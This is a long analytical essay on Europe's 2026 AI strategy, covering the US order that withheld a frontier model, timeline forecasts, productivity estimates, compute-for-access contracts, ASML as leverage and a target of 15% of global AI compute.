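Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, responded to the June order by saying Europe was a trusted partner of the US and not a risk to it. Her answer was consistent with the letter, which did not single out Europe, but it also showed how little the Commission could do. The dispute revived calls to rely less on American technology and to support European AI. The Technological Sovereignty Package has the same aim, but it came nine days before the order and so was not a response to it.

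Five days after the order, CEPS, a Brussels think tank, drew a different lesson, arguing in a commentary that Europe had six months, until mid-December 2026, to regulate AI that it was not building itself. Adshead's *Data dive* (2026), in Computer Weekly, took up the phrase "kill switch" and asked whether European industrial policy could close the gap with the US.

The June order was a poor example of a "kill switch" aimed at foreigners, because it arose from a dispute between Washington and a single company and affected American customers just as severely for the first two weeks. The US also had reasons to end it quickly. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and RANE warned that restrictions could help Chinese competitors win foreign customers.

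The order showed that a promise from the supplier is not enough. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5 in Europe and publicly disagreed with the government, but still withdrew the model the same night. Britain's closer ties did not help. Its AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Hosting the model in Europe would probably not have kept it running, because the licence requirement also covered transfers within foreign countries. Compute for access, the strategy's proposed exchange of data centre sites for dependable use of models, would therefore need a commitment from the US government as well as from the companies.

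## September 2026: the argument for acting before the year ends

The June order showed that European users can lose a model overnight, but not how fast governments have to respond. The September coverage gave three answers. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* calls on governments to begin far-reaching action in 2026, the headline on Stanciuc's report gives Europe one year, and Madsen quoted Vestager as expecting the window to close in three to five years.

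The phrase "one year" probably began as an editor's shorthand. It doesn't appear on the strategy's home page or in the introduction to Part A, and none of the contributors quoted in *trend* mentions twelve months. In the summary directly under the headline, Stanciuc writes that the group is asking for decisions "this year". Reading "this year" as "one year" moves the deadline from December 2026 to September 2027.

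Vestager's figure is compatible with the strategy's date because hers marks when it becomes too late and the strategy's marks when to begin. The gap between them is the time the work takes. If the deadline is autumn 2031, a five-year project has to start by autumn 2026 and a four-year project by autumn 2027. Vestager reasoned similarly when she told Børsen that three to five years is not long for building, developing and becoming a different kind of customer.

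Large data centres are among the slowest items to complete. In the compute forecast behind *Europe 2031*, most of the capacity that Europe decides on in 2026 opens four to five years later, in 2030 or 2031. If the window closes at the latest date in Vestager's range, a data centre that takes five years to build has to be started in 2026. One that takes four could start about a year later, which happens to match the headline's one year. If the window closes at the earliest date, autumn 2029, Europe should have started in 2024 or 2025. Work that takes a year, such as hiring specialists or negotiating a contract, could wait until at least 2028 in either case.

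One date therefore cannot fit all of the more than 40 recommendations, and Madsen reports that the group wanted some of them to begin the following week. A common date is still useful in politics, where work without one tends to slip. But the home page sets no threshold for what counts as far-reaching action, so a minister who announced a working group in December could claim to have met the deadline. Headlines also blurred a later deadline. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that the EU's envoy for industrial AI gave Europe 12 to 18 months to create momentum and direction. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) describes this as the time left to catch up.

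### The five first steps

Stanciuc reports that the strategy names five things for Brussels to do first. The agency report in trend picks out five recommendations, which are probably the same ones:

- Willing member states form an alliance to secure supply chains, using chokepoints that Europe already controls, above all ASML's lithography machines.
- European institutions bring in leading AI experts and leading AI technology.
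- Governments make it easier to build AI data centres.
- Europe hardens its critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats.
- Europe becomes the world market leader in technology for testing AI systems and making them safe.

Governments could begin only some of these proposals before the end of 2026. An alliance of the willing needs no unanimous vote, so a few countries could announce one within weeks. Hiring can also start quickly. National and local authorities mostly decide data centre permits, and the EU's fast-track zones still depended on a draft law. Market leadership is a result that depends on customers, so governments would first have to choose a way to pursue it, such as buying European testing tools themselves.

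### How soon could transformative AI arrive?

The case for acting quickly has four premises: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, access to the best models will then be essential, Europe has no secure access to them, and it will therefore depend on foreign decisions. Nič thinks readers who consider such AI unlikely to arrive soon could set the document aside at once if the authors had not replied to people who prefer to wait.

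The strategy plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive by the end of the decade, which was on the early side of what European researchers considered plausible in 2025. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The researchers reviewed about 300 publications and compared expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models. They then checked whether a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would stop progress. They concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, but with substantial uncertainty throughout.

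The paper reappeared in May 2026, but its evidence ends in November 2025. Its examples of what AI could not yet do, such as reliably running a small vending machine business, describe models that are now more than a year old. The paper is also not an independent check on the strategy, because Michiel Bakker worked on both. He, Juijn and Negele wrote *Europe 2031* with four others, and Jahangir (2026) interviewed Negele about it in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*

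Forecasts from November 2026 give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

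These forecasts came two months after the strategy, so they could not have informed it. They do support its premise, which is only that transformative AI *may* arrive within years. They are a weaker basis for exact dates. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Its forecast could also change again, since it moved so far in one update. Before that update, even the author who expected the milestone soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

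The dates also refer to different events. The two November forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, whereas the strategy defines transformative AI by its effects on society. Hospitals, factories and courts take time to reorganise, so a system that could outperform most experts in 2028 might not reshape the economy until the 2030s. The delay would be much shorter for cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a new model the day he gets it.

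If the November forecasts are right, the strategy's priorities would need to change. A data centre that Europe approves in late 2026 would open two or three years after Sentinel's date, but governments could sign access contracts and improve cyber defences before that date. The slowest and most expensive proposals make most sense if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, near the start of the range that Negele and colleagues gave. Very short timelines strengthen the case for acting at once, though with less emphasis on construction.

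The Commission had already accepted that AI was moving fast. Negele and colleagues quote von der Leyen telling a budget conference in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". The Commission also reports that experts consulted by its AI Office expect one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history. The EU's own plans have therefore probably progressed slowly because of money, national budget procedures and the need for 27 governments to agree, rather than because its leaders doubted the pace of AI.

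### What Aghion and Acemoglu expected in 2024

The two economics laureates on the council had published very different estimates of AI's effect on productivity, but neither expected anything close to what the strategy prepares for.

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate or assist 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all work. With an average cost saving of about 14.4%, productivity rises by a total of 0.66% over the decade (0.046 × 0.144).

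Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, also in 2024. They kept Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence on its inputs differently, and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra growth each year. They made a second estimate by assuming that AI would raise growth about as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, or digital technology in the US around 2000. Growing 0.68 points faster each year for ten years would make an economy about 7% more productive than it would otherwise have been.

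| Estimate from 2024 | Extra growth per year (percentage points) | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 0.07 | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula, low | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula, median | 0.68 | 7.0% |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula, high | 1.24 | 13.1% |
| Aghion and Bunel, earlier technologies | 0.8 to 1.3 | 8.3% to 13.8% |

The EU's yearly output is about €18 trillion, so Acemoglu's estimate would be worth roughly €120 billion a year by the end of the decade and Aghion's median about €1.3 trillion. Aghion's figure is large enough to justify a serious European policy even if AI doesn't become transformative. But the gains in both calculations come from firms using AI, and the strategy leaves out how to help firms adopt it.

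Neither estimate is a strong test of the premise that transformative AI is near. Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on experiments with the writing and customer-service tools of about 2023, and he did not account for the possibility that AI would transform scientific research. Aghion's comparison with electricity and computing assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies, so it cannot show whether AI will outdo them.

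Acemoglu kept the 0.66% figure when the journal *Economic Policy* published his paper in early 2025. Aghion has not given a new number, but in July 2026 he predicted in DW's *AI* (2026) that AI would destroy some jobs and create others, and warned that Europe could repeat its mistake with information technology, which the US embraced more fully. He wanted more long-term research funding and venture capital, and a Franco-German agency modeled on DARPA, which develops technology for the American military.

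Aghion also told DW that Europe could build a lot of specialised AI, especially for health, where he thinks its data are much better than America's. That is somewhat at odds with a strategy centred on access to the most capable general-purpose models. A hospital could use both, and Aghion may want both, but a government with limited money has to decide which to fund first.

### Does Europe need the best models?

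The strategy claims that access to the best models will be essential. That claim needs stronger cases than summarising a contract, which a lawyer can probably do with last year's model, but the market offers some support for it. Nič notes that European model developers earn less than 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and that the two companies' annualised revenue grew from $4 billion to $100 billion in two years. In *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, Barczentewicz (2026) found in May that the gap between frontier systems and the next-best alternatives was widening.

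Revenue shows which products customers prefer when they have the choice, but not whether they could do without them. A European bank that lost its preferred model might pay a little more, or work a little more slowly, with another. The American companies also benefit from better-known products and much more computing power. Nič puts the US share of the world's AI capacity at around 75%.

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the entrepreneur and author Jo Caudron argues that Europe needs the most useful models and should concentrate on spreading their benefits through the economy. He rejects the fear of foreign domination, saying that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order it also depends on.

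Caudron's point about usefulness holds for most office work but is much weaker where someone is working against you. A defender with the second-best model may miss flaws that an attacker with the best one finds, however well the defender's model performs on other tasks. The same could apply to a drug company racing a rival to a patent. His argument about superpowers concerns an all-out attack. Restrictions on access are a more realistic threat, because the US government withheld two models in June without disturbing the world order.

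The importance of having the best model also depends on how fast AI improves. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that co-published the study by Negele and colleagues, estimates that European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. A buyer loses little by being a year behind if progress is slow, but if the November forecasts are right, a year could be the difference between a helpful assistant and a system that does the work of a research team. The premise about access is therefore much weaker for anyone who doubts that transformative AI is close.

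### How lasting would the dependence be?

The claim that Europe lacks secure access is the easiest of the four to defend. European customers could use Fable 5 on most days of the summer, but no contract protected them on the days they could not. Chinese models are an uncertain fallback because, Nič reports, China is considering similar restrictions.

Europe has some power to bargain over foreign decisions, because suppliers want European revenue and the world's leading chipmakers need ASML's machines. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that market size and chokepoints give Europe this leverage in theory, but expects geopolitical sensitivities and partners' worries about spreading more transformative AI to limit its use in practice. An ASML embargo against the US, for example, would also hurt the Dutch company and put the American military guarantee at risk. Europe is therefore unlikely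 to use its strongest lever over a three-week interruption, and a foreign government would know that.

The strategy and *Europe 2031* both answer the argument about revenue by saying that, while computing power is scarce, a company that cuts off Europeans can sell the capacity at home. In Nič's summary, governments or commercial interest push companies to serve domestic buyers first.

If all four premises hold, Europe should reduce its dependence, and doing so sooner is better. But a deadline requires the further claim that dependence becomes permanent. The group makes that claim, warning, according to trend, that the EU could become "irrevocably" dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals.

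There is some reason to believe Europe should act before the year ends. American companies value Europe's sites and electricity most while they are short of places to build data centres, and each one they open elsewhere reduces what Europe can ask for. If AI also speeds up AI research, as the AI Futures Project thinks it already does at one company, the leaders could advance too fast for a late starter to keep up. But neither process has an obvious point of no return in December 2026. The evidence better supports the home page's milder claim, that the window is closing a little further every month, than a deadline in any particular year.

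### Which steps pay off if progress slows?

The authors argue against a wait-and-see approach because preparation cannot begin once transformative AI has arrived. Data centres take years to build, and institutions change even more slowly. The authors add that many of the recommendations would be worthwhile in any case. Nič lists faster permits, more experts in public administration and better protection against cyberattacks, and concludes that Europe would at least end up with better infrastructure and public offices.

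The argument works like insurance. A measure that costs €1 billion and would prevent €20 billion of damage is worth taking if the chance of needing it is above 5%, so a government can doubt the forecasts and still act. If the measure would also bring benefits without transformative AI, that threshold is even lower. But the reasoning depends on how much each measure costs, and the strategy's proposals vary enormously.

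Cyber defence is the easiest measure to justify. Existing models can find and exploit software flaws, so hospitals and grid operators need protection even if AI never improves again. Hiring experts costs little beyond their salaries, and ministries that understand AI would also make fewer mistakes when buying ordinary software. An alliance on chip supply chains would be useful in any trade dispute, provided its members do not cause the dispute themselves. Testing and safety technology is a riskier investment, because demand for it depends on how widely AI is used.

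The Centre for Future Generations looked for measures that would be useful in several possible AI futures, including one in which progress levels off. Its list also starts with AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure. It recommends mapping Europe's semiconductor dependencies and building a high-security data centre under European control, because physical infrastructure takes years to build. One secure data centre is a far smaller commitment than tripling Europe's share of the world's computing capacity.

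The authors' reply applies least to that tripling. Schnitzer put the investment needed for data centres by 2030 at about €1.3 trillion, and said that European companies could not manage it alone. The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, warns that governments might also have to offer subsidies, tax breaks, relaxed environmental rules or softer ownership terms, which could offset the gains. It expects hosting data centres to bring some benefits directly, such as experience in building and running them. Many other benefits depend on Europe using the sites as bargaining power. If AI progress slowed and computing became plentiful, that power would shrink just when Europe had to pay for the sites.

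If American companies financed the buildings and chips, they would bear most of the loss in that case. European households and firms could still have to pay for power lines and substations that the data centres no longer needed. A grid connection on an old industrial site can serve a factory instead, whereas chips lose most of their value within a few years. Governments that are unsure about the forecasts could therefore start with permits and grid connections, and let the companies decide how many chips to install and when.

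## The plan to secure access to foreign frontier models

Nič reports that *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* favours foreign models, an approach the paper calls managed dependence. It proposes that Europe offer sites for data centres in exchange for access, and use its control over parts of the chip supply chain as further bargaining power.

### What a European frontier project would cost

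The paper estimates that a serious attempt to catch up with the leading developers would cost around €800 billion in its first three years, according to Nič. That is about €267 billion a year, which is 1.5% of the EU's output and more than the EU's annual budget. The €30 billion gigafactory scheme would pay for about six weeks of that spending.

Other estimates are far lower. The Centre for Future Generations put the first three years of a "CERN for AI", a shared European laboratory named after the particle physics centre near Geneva, at €30 billion to €35 billion. Anton Leicht, one of the strategy's Research Leads, has costed a joint frontier project by a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed, who presents a podcast interview with him. The think tank wanted a laboratory that could lead in fields such as climate and cybersecurity and earn some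 of its money from licences and renting out computing capacity. Leicht's project would aim at the frontier, but countries outside the EU could share the cost. Even with these differences, the estimates vary so widely that €800 billion is best read as "hundreds of billions", which is precise enough for the strategy's argument.

They think a half-hearted attempt would be "probably the worst of all possible paths". By their figures, customers pay a hundred times more for access to American frontier models than for a European "fast follower", a developer that reproduces the leaders' advances soon afterwards, and Europe received only 5% to 6% of the world's private AI investment in 2025. IPS Journal reports that investors value Mistral, a French company and Europe's largest model developer, at €11 billion, and one of its American rivals at $965 billion. A project with a tenth of the necessary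 money would therefore probably produce a model that few customers chose, and it would use up funds that could have gone into cyber defence or power lines.

The EU's own efforts look rather like that half-hearted attempt. In February 2026 the Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that will fund a single project to train a large European model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In November von der Leyen said that Europe needed €500 billion for AI, including its own frontier models (trend.at, *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026). That money would also have to pay for general computing power, leaving far less for a frontier project than the strategy estimates it would need.

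### The case for building anyway

The Centre for Future Generations lists data theft, service restrictions and unfavourable terms of trade among the risks of relying on American or Chinese developers. It wants Europe to pool resources with like-minded countries to reach the necessary scale. Leicht argues that once frontier AI is a core input to the economy, the countries that own it will keep pulling ahead, and a country without it could do little if a dominant power wanted its land or a military base.

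Leicht helped lead the drafting of a strategy that favours access to foreign models. That strategy is compatible with building a joint model if contracts cover the years before the joint model is ready, but a government with good access might lose interest in paying for the joint model.

Mistral would be the obvious company to build on. In September 2025 ASML paid $1.5 billion for an 11% stake and became its largest shareholder (Reuters, *Analysis-ASML-Mistral AI deal boosts Europe tech hopes as Trump rivalry heats up*, 2025). The deal showed that a large European company would invest heavily in a European developer, but $1.5 billion is less than 0.2% of the strategy's estimate.

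Whether half-measures are worthwhile depends on what the model is for. Sales figures are a good guide if Europe wants to compete with OpenAI for customers, but they are much less useful for judging a fallback, because nobody pays much for one until the main supply fails. A European model a year behind the frontier would keep hospitals and ministries working during an American restriction. A buyer with an alternative can also bargain harder.

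But open-weight models may already give Europe a fallback that costs almost nothing. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where no supplier can switch it off. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) points out in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that these models, many of them Chinese, have significantly narrowed the gap with Silicon Valley and that European firms are adopting them widely. A modest European project would still be useful if China stopped releasing new ones. It would need to stay close to the best open-weight models, which would cost much less than matching OpenAI.

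Building would not end Europe's dependence either. The essay *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that a country which builds AI computing at home replaces its dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign hardware and maintenance, and that its own models will still lag behind the leaders. A large part of the €800 billion would presumably go to American chip designers.

### How compute for access works

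In July 2025, RAND Europe (2025), a policy research institute, had already advised the Commission to stop pursuing self-sufficiency at every level of the technology. It suggested "strategic indispensability", meaning that Europe would host AI infrastructure that others need and use it to negotiate continued access to computing power and frontier models. The September strategy turns this idea into a contract with specific promises and penalties.

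American and Chinese companies are struggling to find sites where they can build data centres and connect them to the grid quickly. Europe has cheap electricity in France, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, and Germany and Poland have old industrial sites whose existing grid connections can carry gigawatts. In a "compute for access" deal, the host country offers a site and a fast permit. In return, the company agrees by contract to give the host the same access to its models as customers in the company's home country have, including access to restricted programmes such as Anthropic's Glasswing.

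Nič explains that the data centre makes the promise enforceable. The company will have spent tens of billions of euros on a building in Europe that runs on European electricity. If it breaks the contract, it loses its favourable electricity supply and, in the extreme case, the chips, which would then go elsewhere.

Schnitzer wants the EU to do more to attract foreign investment because European companies cannot pay for all the data centres themselves, according to medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026). *Rechenleistung, Resilienz, Souveränität*, a German summary published by manage it, describes the approach as access before autarky, combined with European control of critical infrastructure. These two aims can conflict. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) reports that the heads of 25 European cloud companies asked in March for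 strict rules on ownership and "effective control" in the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to speed up the building of data centres. If lawmakers agreed, the Act could make Europe less attractive to the foreign companies that are supposed to build data centres under the strategy.

### One data centre, from permit to breach

Suppose an American AI company wants to build a one-gigawatt data centre on the site of a closed steelworks in Poland. Schnitzer's figures for Europe, €1.3 trillion for 45 gigawatts, imply that it would cost about €29 billion. Assume that €20 billion of that is for chips.

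The Polish government offers the site with its old grid connection, promises a permit within a year, and sells the company electricity for €20 per megawatt-hour less than other large users pay. A one-gigawatt site running at full power uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so the discount is worth about €175 million annually. The Commission would have to check that the discount was a lawful subsidy. In return, the company promises that any model it sells to Americans will be available in Poland on the same day, at the same price and with the same limits on use. If it opens a closed programme for defenders, Polish hospitals and grid operators can join on the same terms as American ones.

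Poland has to get this signed before it issues the permit, since afterwards it has much less to offer. It also needs other European countries to ask for similar terms. If Portugal offers a comparable site without demanding access, the company will go there, and may well serve Polish customers anyway for as long as that suits it. Common minimum terms across the EU would prevent that.

Two years after the data centre opens, the company releases a new model and doesn't have enough capacity for everyone. It serves American customers first and tells Polish ones to wait six months. Poland gives notice of a breach and ends the electricity discount. The company loses €175 million a year, or 0.6% of what it invested, and might gladly accept that loss to keep its best American customers happy.

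The threat of losing the chips is much stronger. If they lose value evenly over five years, the €20 billion of chips the company installed are now worth €12 billion, and few companies would risk that over a six-month delay. But the threat weakens as the chips age. After four years they are worth €4 billion, unless the company has replaced some. Poland therefore has the most leverage while the company is still investing in the site.

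Poland also needs a clear right in the contract to take over the chips, because a court might otherwise treat the seizure as expropriation and order compensation. Banks often lend against the equipment, so they would respond to such a clause by asking to be paid first or charging more interest. Harsher penalties make the site less attractive, and the proposal works only where companies want European sites badly enough to accept it.

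Proving a breach could be difficult too. A company can give foreign customers slower answers, stricter filters or lower usage limits without withdrawing the model, and a Polish hospital would struggle to tell whether an American hospital was getting better service. Someone would have to test the service in both countries regularly. The contract also would not help Poland if the company kept its strongest model for its own researchers, because American customers would not have it either.

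### Would Europe keep its bargaining power?

Caffarra thinks such contracts would fail in the long run. She was writing about *Europe 2031* and an essay by Leicht on industrial AI, but *Europe 2031* contains the same exchange of energy and permits for model access. She argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, that bargaining power depends on having alternatives, and that a factory loses its alternatives once it is deeply integrated with one company's model. She adds that circumstances change, and that long-term contracts are "almost never enforceable" when they do.

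Caffarra compares the proposal with Europe's experience of American internet platforms. European businesses built on search engines and app stores, believing that the owners needed them and would treat them fairly. The owners then favoured their own services. With AI the customer would hand over more, because a model that helps run a factory has to take in the factory's processes, trade secrets, prices and correspondence. She doubts that this information would stay in Europe.

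Unlike the app developers, the host in a compute-for-access deal can reach an expensive asset on European soil, so "almost never enforceable" is too sweeping for the first years of a data centre. Her point about alternatives is harder to answer. The penalty may protect access to a model, but it does little about the price or the conditions once a company has reorganised its work around that model. Governments could reduce that risk by requiring public bodies to buy software that works with several models.

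The Future Society describes a similar danger in a report on European AI sovereignty, summarised in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. It says Europe's most serious dependencies may come from deals that look beneficial at first but slowly erode its ability to decide for itself, such as infrastructure investments and model access agreements. Governments should therefore ask whether each data centre would make it easier or harder to change supplier five years later.

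How much guaranteed access is worth also depends on how the AI market develops. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sets out four possibilities, depending on whether models become interchangeable and whether they stay expensive to build. Each would change the value of the strategy's bargain:

| Gahntz's scenario | Market | Likely value of guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable models, cheap to build | Low, because many suppliers compete |
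| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable models, expensive to build | Moderate, because Europe needs a supplier but can switch |
| Specialized Frontiers | Different models for different fields, cheap to build | Mixed, because Europe would need many separate contracts |
| Big AI | Each generation needs more computing, data and money | High, but the companies also have the most power |

The strategy is essentially a plan for the Big AI case. In the Generic AI case, Europe would have traded sites and cheap power for something it could have bought from anyone, though it would still have the data centres. Shorter contracts, or a clause that raises the electricity price if models become interchangeable, would limit that loss.

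### When the company's own government forbids it

Compute for access is hardest to enforce when the company wants to keep its promise but its government won't allow it, as happened to Anthropic in June. The American government could order the company in the Polish example to stop serving foreigners. Wilful violations of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million each. Neither an electricity discount nor the threat of losing €12 billion of chips would persuade managers to take that risk.

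Contracts commonly excuse a party that the law prevents from performing. If this contract did, Poland would lose the model and have no claim. The parties could instead agree that the penalty applies whatever the reason for the interruption. The company would then be insuring Poland against actions by the American government, over which it has limited influence. It would want a much better deal in return, and some companies would refuse.

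Such a clause could still be worth having. It would give a large American company with €12 billion at stake a reason to argue against the order in Washington. It would also leave Poland with a gigawatt of computing power to run an open-weight or European model. The Future Society says Europe could also ask for a guaranteed share of computing capacity. That would be easier to secure than access to a particular model, because the machines are in Poland, while the company can withdraw the model from anywhere. Washington could respond by blocking replacement chips and software updates, so the fallback might last only a few years.

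A compute-for-access deal could not restore a model that a government had ordered a company to withhold. The host would get compensation and a substitute, so its access would not be "guaranteed". Europe would therefore also need a commitment from the American government, such as several months' notice before any restriction or an exemption for hospitals and power companies. The Future Society asks whether foreign states would have enough reason to make such promises when so much of the technology, from chip design to models, comes from outside Europe. A company short of electricity gains a lot from a data centre in Poland, but its government gains less and may prefer to have the data centre at home.

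### What the alliance could do with ASML

The proposed alliance of willing member states could put pressure on governments as well as companies, above all through ASML's machines.

ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct that light from a patterned mask to a silicon wafer, where it prints circuits too fine for older machines to produce economically. TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, depends on these machines. So do the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel and Micron in the US.

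The alliance could not stop a delivery, because the Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences. For reasons of public security, the government can also control goods that are not on the EU's common list of items with both civilian and military uses. An article in Tech Policy Press gives this national control as its main objection to claims of European leverage, and adds that the US government prefers to deal with European governments one at a time. Two Dutch decisions on exports followed American priorities. In 2019 the Netherlands withdrew the licence for exports of the most advanced machines to China after its prime minister visited the White House, and in 2023 it restricted more equipment, when China accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue.

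The EU could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. Under it, a qualified majority of member states can find that a foreign country is using trade or investment measures to force a policy change on the EU or one of its members. The Commission can then respond, including with export restrictions. The Netherlands could not veto such a finding alone. But the June order came with no demands on Europe, so it would hardly have counted as coercion. The instrument would fit better if Washington offered to restore access in exchange for, say, weaker European rules on technology companies.

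An embargo would take effect slowly, whereas the US can withdraw a model in one evening. Existing machines would keep running for some time, though they need ASML's engineers and spare parts, and the embargo would mainly affect chip factories that had yet to open. It would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea first. Their factories make most of the relevant chips, so Europe would have to cut off two friendly countries to put serious pressure on American AI companies. Fewer chips would also make computing power scarcer, and companies serve their home customers first when computing power is scarce.

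ASML depends on the US as well. It develops and makes important parts of its light source in San Diego, at Cymer, an American company it bought in 2013. American export rules can also cover foreign machines that contain American parts or technology. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries to American customers, Washington could block exports of those parts, and ASML might be unable to build its best machines for anyone.

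Retaliation could spread well beyond chips. According to Umair Ghori of Bond University, President Trump threatened in early 2026 to raise tariffs on countries that resisted his plan to annex Greenland, including the Netherlands, but then backed down. The EU exported goods worth about €530 billion to the US in 2024. An extra 10% tariff on all of them would come to as much as €53 billion a year if trade stayed the same, nearly twice ASML's total sales in 2024. Trump's retreat suggests such threats have limits, but the Dutch government would have to decide without knowing what those limits are.

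ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, is sceptical of this kind of control. *ASML's warning for Europe* (Blackman, 2026) reports his criticism of the EU's plans for semiconductor controls. Fouquet argued in June that no region holds enough of the AI supply chain to direct events by deciding who gets chips, and that Europe might do better to loosen its rules. He has a commercial interest, since restrictions reduce ASML's sales, but his reasoning still applies to the alliance because a country that blocks one step of the chain usually needs something from the next step.

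The argument for using ASML as leverage is stronger without an embargo. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, whom the Tech Policy Press article cites, point out that Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China. The Netherlands could make further cooperation, which Washington regularly requests, depend on assurances about AI access. This would do far less damage than cutting off Taiwan. The article accepts the reasoning but argues that the leverage belongs to the Netherlands rather than to Europe, and that the Netherlands and the United States depend on each other unequally. Other alliance members could help by promising to share the cost of American retaliation and to refuse separate deals.

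After the June shutdown, the investor Judith Dada proposed a wider group in *The Economist*, according to *The Future’s Not Set*. It would combine ASML with South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. The essay argues that each chokepoint is fragile alone, but that together they might win access to American frontier models and withstand more pressure. It also says the coalition would probably be politically difficult to build, because Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence and Washington could offer any one member an exemption if it left the others. European countries could at least agree on a common position first, starting with what they would do for the Netherlands if the US imposed tariffs on Dutch goods.

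## The target of 15% of the world's AI computing by 2030

Europe's other main source of bargaining power would be data centres. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* proposes raising Europe's share of the world's AI compute from about 5% to 15% by 2030. The EU's envoy for industrial AI presented the same target in November, according to Cuomo (2026) in *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*. Because the rest of the world is also building data centres, tripling Europe's share would probably require about thirty times its present capacity, measured in gigawatts.

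### Where the 5% comes from

Most published shares of AI computing come originally from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI chips and data centres. Nič credits the strategy's starting figures to Epoch AI's paper *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Those figures are just under 5% for the EU, about 75% for the US and 15% for China. The researchers listed about 500 AI supercomputers from public sources and added up their performance by country as of March 2025. They estimated that the list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total.

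Such low coverage can distort the shares. China's share in the data reached about 40% in early 2022 and then fell to 15%, and the researchers were unsure whether the rise was real. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also used Epoch's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they could count only verified systems. The bank MUFG charts the same shares in its newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026), but credits Epoch and the Federal Reserve, so the chart is not independent confirmation. Coverage has since improved. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch's list of more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, was equivalent to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026.

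A region's share also depends on the unit. Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so a 5% share would be about 855,000. Planners use gigawatts. Chinese chips do less work per watt, so China has about 5% of the world's compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, according to the compute forecast for Europe 2031. Europe and the US use the same chips, so the choice of unit hardly affects the comparison between them.

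In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates, based on customs records, of where new AI computing power has gone. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished parts of a chip, so trade data can show where they go next. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China. In the first half of 2026 the US share of new computing power was 78%, according to the Taiwanese news service SunMedia.

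| What the estimate counts | US | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | under 5% (EU) |
| Computing power added since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% | part of the remaining 18% |
| Power capacity in 2026, *Europe 2031* forecast | not given | about 11% | about 5% |
| AI Futures Project's assumption for 2026 | 87% | 11% | part of the remaining 2% |

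The last row is an assumption from a May 2026 draft of the Europe 2031 forecast, which rejected it as too low for Europe. The evidence therefore supports "a few per cent" for Europe better than exactly 5%.

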